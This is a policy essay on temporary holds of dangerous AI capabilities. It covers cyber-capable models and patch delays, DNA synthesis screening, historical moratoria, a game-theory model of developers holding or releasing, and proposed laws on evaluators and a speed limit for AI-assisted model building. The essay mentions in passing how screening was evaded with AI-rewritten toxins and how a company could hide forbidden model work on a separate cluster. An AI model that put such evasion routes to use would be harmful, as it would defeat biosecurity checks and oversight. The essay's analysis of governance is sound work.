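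By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. They had too few people to check reports and write fixes, and a longer hold would have helped them only by spreading the same work over more months. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The same money in April might have helped these projects more than another month of restriction.

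### From a released patch to an installed one

A patch protects a computer only after somebody installs it. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average was taken six weeks into the project and leaves out flaws that nobody had yet repaired. Installation then takes much longer. The credit-rating agency Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

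Two weeks plus 107 days is about four months, which is also the shortest estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up in hacking. Half the vulnerable systems would still be exposed then. Moody's data is from February 2026, before Glasswing began, so these times may have changed.

Other surveys also found slow patching. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reported that the median time to patch flaws already under attack rose from 32 to 43 days in Verizon's annual study. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, surveyed companies that manage computer systems for other organisations. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reported that 45 per cent of them took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, which left their customers exposed too.

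Releasing a patch can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, attackers began using serious flaws an average of three days after disclosure. That average covers only the 43 exploited flaws that researchers tracked, and most flaws are never exploited.

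No surge in attacks had appeared by the autumn. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The count cannot show whether this was because repairs came in time or because the flaws were of little use to attackers.

A hold of a few months helps most with products like Firefox, whose makers can fix the code and update users' copies themselves. It helps less with volunteer projects that have a long queue of reports, and even less with hospitals that install patches once a quarter.

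### Biological defences

Some biological defences are also software, and people can improve them within months. Companies that make synthetic DNA compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. They told the suppliers in confidence, and the programs' developers spent about ten months improving them before the researchers published in 2025. The improved programs still missed about 3 per cent of the rewritten toxins most likely to work.

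Better screening software makes no difference at a company that doesn't screen its orders carefully. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested suppliers' screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 of them, and 36 sent the DNA. A terrorist needs only one careless supplier, even though many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009.

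Rules could close that gap, but governments have moved slowly. In 2024 the United States told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to replace this policy, but they had not done so by the start of 2026. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, but the European Parliament and member governments have to approve it, and companies would then need time to comply. In early 2026 neither the United States nor the EU had a law in force requiring every supplier to screen.

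Vaccines and stockpiles take longer still. American regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. That was a record, and it depended on many years of earlier research and billions of dollars of public money. Governments can also cut back their preparations. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

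A four-month hold on a biological capability could give suppliers time to update their screening software, but it would be too short to develop a new vaccine, stockpile protective equipment or pass a law. A government that wants those defences has to start paying for them before a dangerous model appears. It may also need a hold of several years, which would work only if rivals took much longer to catch up in biology than they do in hacking.

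### How norms form

Holding a capability may also give people time to agree on how it should be used. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how international norms develop. Advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, begin by persuading some governments that a practice is wrong. Once enough governments have joined, others follow, largely to protect their reputations. Eventually laws, professional training and official procedures turn the norm into a habit that few people question.

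Finnemore and Sikkink thought the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have joined. Some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. By May 1997, about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported the campaign against landmines. More than 120 signed a treaty banning landmines that December.

A hold gives advocates a working example. In spring 2026, anyone who wanted companies to give defenders early access to hacking models could point to Glasswing. A month later OpenAI announced a similar programme, Daybreak, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, and by September Google had its Fairwind programme.

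A hold also makes it easier for companies to join the norm before the tipping point. A company that agrees to restrict a capability loses few customers while nobody sells it without restrictions, but loses more once a rival does. The norm cannot work without the developers just behind the leaders, especially those that publish their weights. Z.ai's two-week delay in August is a small sign that these developers might join.

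A single hold is too short to create a habit, but repeated holds may create one. Companies get used to telling officials about a launch in advance, write testing into their contracts and hire people to vet customers. After several models, an engineer may find it strange to release one without these steps. But companies could keep following the routines as paperwork after people have forgotten what they were for.

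A successful hold can also weaken support for a norm, because it leaves no victims. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost limbs. VulnCheck cites the small number of attacks as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, although successful repairs would also have kept the number small. Public health has a similar problem. The United States handed out much of its N95 mask reserve during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced those masks when COVID-19 arrived.

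Near misses and demonstrations can partly take the place of victims as evidence of danger, as the Hugging Face break-in did for Amodei, but only if people hear about them. Glasswing's partners at first worked under confidentiality terms, which Anthropic loosened in May so that they could share findings publicly. It is sensible to keep a flaw secret until it is patched, but secrecy after that hides evidence that advocates need.

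### Four earlier restrictions

Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. The four cases below range from a voluntary pause of a few months to export controls that lasted for decades.

| Restriction | Number of actors | Whether others could see a breach | Release condition | What people built meanwhile | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | A small research field | Usually, once scientists published | Hazards assessed, or a way found to contain them | Graded safety rules | A scientific conference replaced it with the rules |
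| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Three states | Easily in the air, with difficulty underground | At first, progress in talks; none after 1959 | Better knowledge of how to detect tests | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| US gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | One government funding 21 affected projects | The funder could, but the definition was unclear | A new federal policy | A study of risks and a review process | The government adopted the policy |
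| US export controls on cryptography, to 2000 | Anyone who could write or copy software | Rarely | None | A system for official access that few people wanted | The government dropped most of the controls |

*Recombinant DNA.* In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as adding genes for antibiotic resistance to bacteria that lacked them. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stronger precautions for riskier experiments.

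One of these precautions was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Biologists needed well over a year to develop a suitable strain. The moratorium ended before this defence was ready, but the most dangerous experiments had to wait for it. The moratorium had no effect on the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, which was starting to use the same methods on pathogens.

*Nuclear tests.* The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year at a time if the talks made progress. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume, though it would give notice first. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest ever conducted.

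Some of the work survived the collapse. The negotiators had learned that they could easily detect tests in the atmosphere but not small ones underground, and the treaty of 1963 banned all tests except those underground. Visible harm from testing also helped bring about the treaty. In 1954, fallout from an American test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and parents in several countries worried about radioactive material in milk.

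*Gain-of-function research.* In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. During the pause, consultants studied the risks and benefits, and an advisory board recommended a new policy. The government ended the pause in December 2017, when it began to require a special review before funding such work.

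The pause met its release condition, but the condition did not require the policy to work well. Officials sent only a handful of projects for the special review over the next few years. People also disagreed about which experiments the pause had covered, especially in US-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause until officials wrote a new policy.

*Cryptography.* The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann wrote the encryption program PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials decode them, but hardly anyone bought it. A 1999 survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the export controls.

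### Conditions for success

The clearest pattern is that the recombinant DNA and gain-of-function pauses, which each named a piece of work that would end them, ended after somebody had done that work. The nuclear moratorium no longer had such a release condition when it collapsed, and the cryptography controls never had one. A stated condition gives supporters something to organise, such as the Asilomar conference, and gives the people under restriction a reason to cooperate. The biologists who wanted to resume their experiments wrote the safety rules themselves.

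Both of these pauses also ended in graded rules. Scientists at Asilomar could let most of the work go ahead while they waited for the weakened bacteria, instead of banning or allowing all of it. Staged release offers the same option in AI.

Restrictions are easier to maintain when there are few actors and breaches are visible, but these conditions were not enough to sustain the nuclear testing moratorium. Only three states took part and none could hide a large explosion, but they faced no penalty for leaving. The number of actors was enough by itself to make controls on cryptography nearly hopeless. This suggests that some AI restrictions would be easier to maintain than others. Training the most advanced models resembles nuclear testing because few can afford it and it needs large facilities, although these are much easier to hide than an explosion. A published hacking model resembles PGP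 because many people can obtain and share copies.

Every restriction also left some parties free to continue. France's nuclear tests gave the Soviet Union an excuse to resume its own, and foreign encryption companies took business from American ones. Such outsiders mattered less during the pause in recombinant DNA research, because a biologist who waited seven months lost little to a secret Soviet laboratory, whereas an AI company that waits may lose customers within weeks.

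Four cases can suggest these conditions but cannot establish them. Two of the four restrictions had a release condition when they ended, and the same two ended with the work done. That match would occur by chance one time in six if the outcomes were unrelated to the release conditions, so anyone who compares several possible explanations is likely to find one that fits. These cases are also famous, and a wider search might find restrictions that failed despite a clear release condition.

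Success is also hard to judge. The recombinant DNA moratorium looks wise partly because the experiments proved much safer than scientists had feared, so nobody learned whether the precautions would have contained a real danger. The cases suggest that holds have little record of success unless they specify the work to be done and make someone responsible for finishing it, and even then they may fail.

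### Holds that last too long or end too soon

Critics fear that temporary restrictions will become permanent. The cryptography controls support this fear, since they had no end date and the intelligence agencies that helped to defend them benefited from weak encryption abroad. The controls also did damage after they ended. American companies had built deliberately weakened encryption into products for export, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use it.

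By contrast, the US National Institutes of Health began to relax its recombinant DNA rules within about three years, as laboratories gained experience without the accidents people had feared. A hold is therefore less likely to become permanent if the restricted group can produce evidence that the danger is small and someone has a duty to review that evidence.

The restriction on access to Anthropic's strongest hacking models may be becoming a lasting one. In October 2026 the company merged Glasswing into a three-tier programme, CNA reported. The top tier is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic vets its members with the US government. A lasting restriction is probably right for this tier, because few people ever have a legitimate reason to attack a power grid.

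The lower tiers are harder to justify as permanent. Individual researchers can apply to do defensive work if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but only organisations can apply to carry out authorised attacks. A talented newcomer has neither a record nor an employer to apply on her behalf, and she may struggle to build a record without the tools her competitors have.

Supporters of holding fear the opposite, that restrictions will lapse before the work is done. This happened with the nuclear moratorium, and Glasswing's results suggest it could happen with AI. Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, a model close to Mythos Preview at finding flaws, in late August. If it did, anyone could download the model more than two months before the November count, when 4,458 reported flaws still had no patch. Anthropic could not have prevented this by holding its own model for longer.

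A hold can expire by default on a set date unless somebody justifies an extension, which protects against the hold becoming permanent. It can instead continue by default until somebody shows that the release condition has been met, which protects against it lapsing too early.

For hacking models, expiry is usually the better default, because other developers catch up within months and an overlong hold mostly deprives honest users. A developer could set a four-month limit and allow itself one two-month extension, provided it published how many widely used products on an agreed list still lacked patches. It would have to end the hold early if a comparable open-weight model appeared.

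The hold should continue by default for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, since a mistaken release could do far more harm than several extra months of delay. The hold still needs a review date, when officials would have to report on screening, stockpiles and vaccines. If a review found that nobody had funded this work, extending the hold without a budget for it would leave the defences unbuilt.

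## Whether one developer can hold alone, and who should decide

A release condition does little good if the developer cannot hold the model back until the condition is met. While one company waits, its rivals can keep selling their models, and the pressure to end the hold grows as they win customers. The usual remedy is a rule that binds every company, but someone has to apply it, and AI companies and governments both have reasons to apply it badly.

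### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each trained a similar dangerous model. Each has to choose whether to hold or release its model without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and show how well each developer does, counting sales, reputation and the damage that a reckless release would do to the industry.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
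| A holds | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding and 1 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both release and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because A would gain by releasing even if it were certain that B would hold.

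Now suppose that a developer that releases while the other holds incurs a penalty of 2, perhaps because customers leave or a regulator fines it. It gets 2 instead of 4, so holding is the best reply to a rival that holds. Releasing is still the best reply to a rival that releases, since 1 is more than 0. Joint holding and joint release are now both stable, and each developer needs assurance that the other will hold. If *p* is A's estimate of the chance that B will hold, A expects 3*p* from holding and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from releasing. Holding is better for A only if *p* is more than one half.

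More rivals make that assurance harder to get. If A has four rivals, and a release by any of them would leave it with nothing, A needs a better than even chance that all four will hold. If each independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 41 per cent.

A law could remove the need for trust by penalising every release, including one that follows a rival's. Releasing when a rival releases would then be worth −1, and holding would be better whatever the rival did. This works only if the authorities are likely enough to notice a breach. If the penalty were 2, they would have to catch more than half of all breaches to make holding the better choice. If it were 10, they would have to catch more than a tenth.

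Repetition can help too. If the developers expect to face the same choice with each new model, A can threaten to release every time after B's first breach. With the original numbers, B would gain 1 once from a breach and lose 2 in every later round, so it should hold if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. The threat would no longer deter B if a single release could give it a lasting lead, which may happen once AI models do much of the work of building their successors.

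### Promises with escape clauses

The original game predicts that no developer will hold alone, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did in 2026. Their holds were mostly short, and a company that is a few months ahead loses little by waiting a few weeks. The game describes long holds better. Companies seem to agree, since their written policies let them stop holding if a rival does not wait.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, originally committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). By June the company had offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches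 called "a pledge that never has to be kept". That description is fair if rivals always gain by releasing. If they face a penalty for releasing, a conditional offer gives each side the assurance it needs to slow down, as long as someone can check whether the condition has been met.

Anthropic's November delay had no such condition about rivals, so it went further than the February policy required. But Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic may end an experiment at any time, so another developer deciding whether to hold cannot safely rely on it.

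OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a more detailed escape clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

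Such a clause has a sensible basis, since withholding a capability achieves little once criminals can get it elsewhere. But it also ties OpenAI's standard to that of its least careful competitor. If every developer promised only to be somewhat safer than the worst, one careless release could lower standards across the industry. The requirement not to increase overall risk limits this danger, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

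Google's releases during Anthropic's delay are not a clear test of whether one developer can hold alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, and contrasts this with Anthropic's caution. But Google had already trained these models. Anthropic had postponed a training run and still released new models on 9 November, so its delay had not yet left a gap in its products for Google to exploit. The releases do show that calls to slow down had not stopped the leading companies from releasing products. The Washington Post made the same observation about OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

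### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks those who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

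In the game, the recruits and reputation a developer gained by holding would count as a bonus. If that bonus were worth more than 1, holding would be the better choice whatever the rival did, even without a law or assurance. Some practices have spread in this way. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Early access for defenders spread from Anthropic to OpenAI and Google. But these practices cost a company little compared with a long delay to a flagship model, and press accounts of OpenAI's reply to the November essay mention no matching delay.

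The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race as well as to copy its safety practices. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. Amodei acknowledges the tension, writing that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

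Nobody has measured either effect, so the argument between them about Anthropic's whole history remains open, but Mowshowitz has the stronger case on long holds. Companies copy a rival's practice when it helps them hire people or win customers, and these gains would have to be very large to make up for months without a new model. Amodei does not rely on example alone. In November he asked for legislation, arguing that a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

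### Five principles and how to check them

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Its five principles, as Mynavi News and Diario TI describe them, are:

1. *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security when they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before its release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
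2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If they found an unacceptable risk, authorities could block release, training or internal use under a defined procedure.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Independent experts with access like an employee's would check what each company did.
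4. *A speed limit.* A significantly more capable model could not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
5. *Pacing.* Authorities could block the training or deployment of models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that supporters of prohibition, such as Representative Casar, think this falls well short of what is needed. It would still do more to solve the competition problem than any company's promise, because it would apply to every frontier developer under American law. How much more it would do depends on whether anyone could detect a breach.

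Embedded evaluators are supposed to make the other measures verifiable. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic could not veto their findings but could require narrowly defined redactions. METR could object publicly to these redactions without revealing what was removed. Organisations with less access, such as SecureBio, needed permission to publish.

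According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says that an evaluator needs expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, freedom to publish, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it for money. Anthropic also admits, the article notes, that its comparison with bank supervision is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank supervisor works for a public authority with legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably dismiss it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory, since they would spend most of their time just keeping up with its internal documents.

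Six people could still check a narrow claim, such as when a training run began or whether a model was doing forbidden work. A regulator that appointed the evaluators and paid them from an industry levy would remove much of the doubt about their independence.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a claim of this kind. The company exempts work on safety, alignment and security, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work falls under these headings and which counts as capabilities work. The distinction is often unclear, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful. An evaluator could read a sample of the jobs the model had run and publish the share of doubtful cases.

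The legal wait would be much longer. Amodei, quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, wrote that it would work as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". If a company trained a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would leave the newest model 106 days to work on its successor, while a 90-day wait would leave 30. Older models could still help during the wait, so progress would slow but not stop.

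The wait would apply only to a "significantly" more capable model, which gives companies a reason to train a series of slightly better ones. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed the full wait. It would also have to inspect the logs of models that companies use only internally, but a company could evade this by running a copy on a separate cluster. Inspectors might find the cluster through its electricity use or a whistleblower, but they would be less likely to notice a few hours of forbidden work on a machine they already knew about.

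Blocking models that pass a capability threshold requires measuring both what a model can do and how safe it is, and safety is much harder to measure. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies devote to improving capabilities, which inspectors could check more easily, but preferred thresholds. He proposes no values for them and would leave an agency to set them. His September essay had suggested checkpoints that a model could pass only with evidence of specific safety properties, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains. A threshold written in advance restrains the regulator as well as the company, because officials would have less room to invent a reason to block a model they disliked.

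Mowshowitz worries that the law's paperwork would be easy to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's frontier AI law that is separate from its own safety policy, and he infers that a company will, if necessary, prepare one document for the authorities and another that it actually follows. A company can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents, since a lawyer will hesitate to make every internal aspiration legally binding. But a regulator that reads only the compliance document will learn little about how the company makes decisions, which is another reason to want evaluators inside the company.

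An agreement between competitors to delay their products can break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from restricting supply. Amodei therefore wants governments to convene discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. These exemptions should cover agreements on safety standards and waiting periods but not on prices or customers, or companies could use them to run an ordinary cartel.

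### Altman and Brockman's proposal

A few hours after Amodei published his essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, issued an OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit would rise in steps as companies showed that their safeguards were adequate, and the first test would be whether people could see and understand what the model was doing.

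Altman and Brockman also want the industry to agree on common safety standards, because a cautious company would otherwise lose to rivals that ignored the risks. They say they would rather go without superintelligence than give up human control to build it. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control.

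OpenAI proposes using perplexity to locate the steps. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses among when it predicts each piece of a text, so lower is better. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. One reason is that models divide text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose two models each give the same twelve-letter passage a probability of 1 in 4,096. If the first divides the passage into three pieces, its perplexity is 16, because 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096, and if the second divides it into four, its perplexity is 8. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the passage equally well. Companies could avoid this problem by measuring predictions per letter on the same unpublished text.

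The statement assigns no role to government and does not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the game, a shared measure would help each developer know what the other was doing, but without an existing penalty for releasing, A should still release even when it can see B holding. OpenAI could reply that a company known to have broken an industry standard would lose customers and staff, but Amodei's race to the top relies on the same mechanism and has the same limits. OpenAI may also expect governments to supply the penalty later. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reporting, and said the United States should lead.

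### Legal powers to hold a model

American law offers the government a choice between a very weak power and a very blunt one. The 2026 executive order provides for a review of up to 30 days, but only if the developer agrees. Export controls are quick and compulsory, but the export-control order that the government used against Anthropic in June came with no public test that the company could pass.

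California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not let officials block a release. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. If California officials learn to tell a sound safety framework from an empty one, a future federal agency could use the same skills to decide whether a hold should end.

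The European Union's AI Act goes further. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and, where necessary, require its provider to reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. These powers took effect in August 2026. They apply to the European market, so they would not stop an American company from training a model in the United States or using it internally, and loss of control may begin at either stage.

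Amodei has asked for stronger American powers since June, when he compared regulating AI to regulating aircraft. He proposed then mandatory testing of models above a threshold of computing power, and authority to block those that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. Anthropic privately showed lawmakers a narrower draft bill. It would have allowed blocking only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), and only if the danger was imminent, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported that the Commerce Department would in effect have been the only agency able to stop a model.

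Critics said that the bill let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. That is partly unfair, because a minimum level of harm prevents officials from blocking a model over something trivial. The requirement that harm be imminent is harder to defend, because a model that could help someone design a pathogen may be very dangerous even if nobody knows of a specific plot. By the time an attack is imminent, blocking the model is probably too late. Making one department responsible would give companies consistent answers, but the Commerce Department also promotes American business.

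The draft would have overridden state laws, whereas Amodei wrote in his November essay that federal rules should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. One of Anthropic's leading lobbyists has promised to revise the draft, including its treatment of state laws. Until a new version appears, it is reasonable to judge the company by both the draft and the essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks Anthropic is lobbying for minimal oversight, regardless of the essays.

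### Company, government or international body

| Who decides | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows its own model best | Earns money from release, and sometimes publicity from holding | To its board and investors | Usually none for people it refuses |
| A national government | Depends on how many good testers it employs | May want the model for its own military, or favour friendly companies | To voters and the legislature, except where it keeps its reasons secret | To the courts, if the law provides for it |
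| An international body | Would have to borrow staff from states and companies | No single owner, but rival states may block decisions | Distant from voters | Only if its members create a tribunal |

A developer can act fastest because it sees test results first and can stop a training run the same day without having to prove anything. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes act against its immediate commercial interest. But the people who would suffer from a bad release have no say in the decision, and a researcher who is denied access to a restricted model generally has nowhere to complain.

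Unlike a single developer, a government can bind every company in the country, and a court can overrule it. But governments also have their own interests, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon cast doubt on the motive for the June order. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei has written at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei did ask for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions in his June essay, though he gave little detail about what form it should take.

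Licensed private testers could supply expertise that a government lacks. But developers might choose the most lenient tester, as banks before 2008 could shop among credit-rating agencies for the best rating. A regulator could assign testers at random and withdraw the licence of any that repeatedly missed serious faults.

International control best fits the danger, since a virus or a runaway agent would not stop at a border, but it is also the furthest from being ready. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but a hotline cannot hold a model back, and Amodei warns that an authoritarian state might secretly break a stricter agreement. Scher and colleagues would address this with inspections under a treaty, which would take years to negotiate. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*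 (2026), Amodei would meanwhile combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and stronger protection for model weights. These measures would make it safer for American companies to wait, because Chinese companies would take longer to catch up, but they may also make China less willing to enter any agreement. Mowshowitz, who thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei does, sees less need to worry about China.

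A developer should be free to begin a hold immediately, and an agency should be able to impose one for a short fixed period on preliminary evidence. For the most dangerous capabilities, the agency should also decide when the hold ends, because that is when the developer has most to gain from optimistic test results. To extend its hold past the fixed period, the agency should have to publish its reasons, omitting only details that would help an attacker, and say what evidence would change its mind. The developer should be able to appeal to a court with access to the secret material. This arrangement would be slower than an order like the one in June, but the developer would know what it had to do.

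### Government as a picker of customers

Altman objected to the release of GPT-5.6 Sol because the government had approved his customers one by one. An official who can grant access to a powerful tool can reward supporters and punish critics, and a company that depends on official approval may stop criticising the government. Even an honest official may know little about which organisations most need the model.

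A restricted release still requires someone to choose who gets access, and a company's list has its own biases. A developer is likely to favour large customers and may refuse a competitor. It would be better for the government to approve categories of applicant, such as operators of power grids or maintainers of software with more than a million users, and for anyone in a category to qualify after an identity and security check. If the company or the government refused an applicant, it would give a reason, and the applicant could ask an independent panel to review the decision. Officials would have to choose individual customers only for the few capabilities that hardly anybody has a legitimate reason to use.

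### Rules that protect incumbents

Le Pogam also argues that rules for frontier companies will favor those that can afford many lawyers, and that these companies will write the rules and keep newcomers out. Economists call this regulatory capture. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it by frightening people.

Fixed compliance costs do take a larger share of revenue from small companies. A cost of $10 million a year is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Amodei's law would exempt smaller developers, but the exemption would end just as a newcomer began to compete with the leaders. A threshold could also favour a company that had passed it before the law took effect, because later arrivals would have to meet a standard that the earlier company never met.

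Some of the proposed rules would help the leader's competitors. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would slow the leader most and give everyone else time to catch up, so a leader that only wanted to keep competitors out would have little reason to seek one. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies differently, arguing that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are discussing AI regulation in public and are largely wary of the industry. Anthropic's draft bill somewhat weakens his argument, since it was confidential until Politico obtained it. Publishing such drafts, applying safety standards to existing models as well as new ones, and paying small developers' testing costs would make capture harder.

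### Defenders without access

Restricted access protects the public partly by letting defenders use a model before attackers have a similar one, but the defenders who get access tend to be large and American. Glasswing's first partners included Apple and Microsoft, and only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in June. Once a comparable open-weight model appeared, a small software company in Nairobi or a hospital in Lisbon would face the same attackers as their American counterparts, without having had time to prepare with the restricted model.

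These defenders still benefit when the makers of widely used products such as Firefox fix flaws in their software. Those fixes don't help with software that only one country or one hospital uses, and a foreign government may be unwilling to let its national defences depend on an American company that the US government can order to end its access overnight.

A developer could license trusted security firms in other countries to scan local systems, which would spread the benefit without giving each hospital a copy of the tool. Governments could reserve places for foreign emergency response teams under an agreement that their countries observe the same restrictions. Such an agreement would also ease the competition problem, because a country that gets no protection from a hold has little reason to respect it and good reason to support an open-weight model that would end it.
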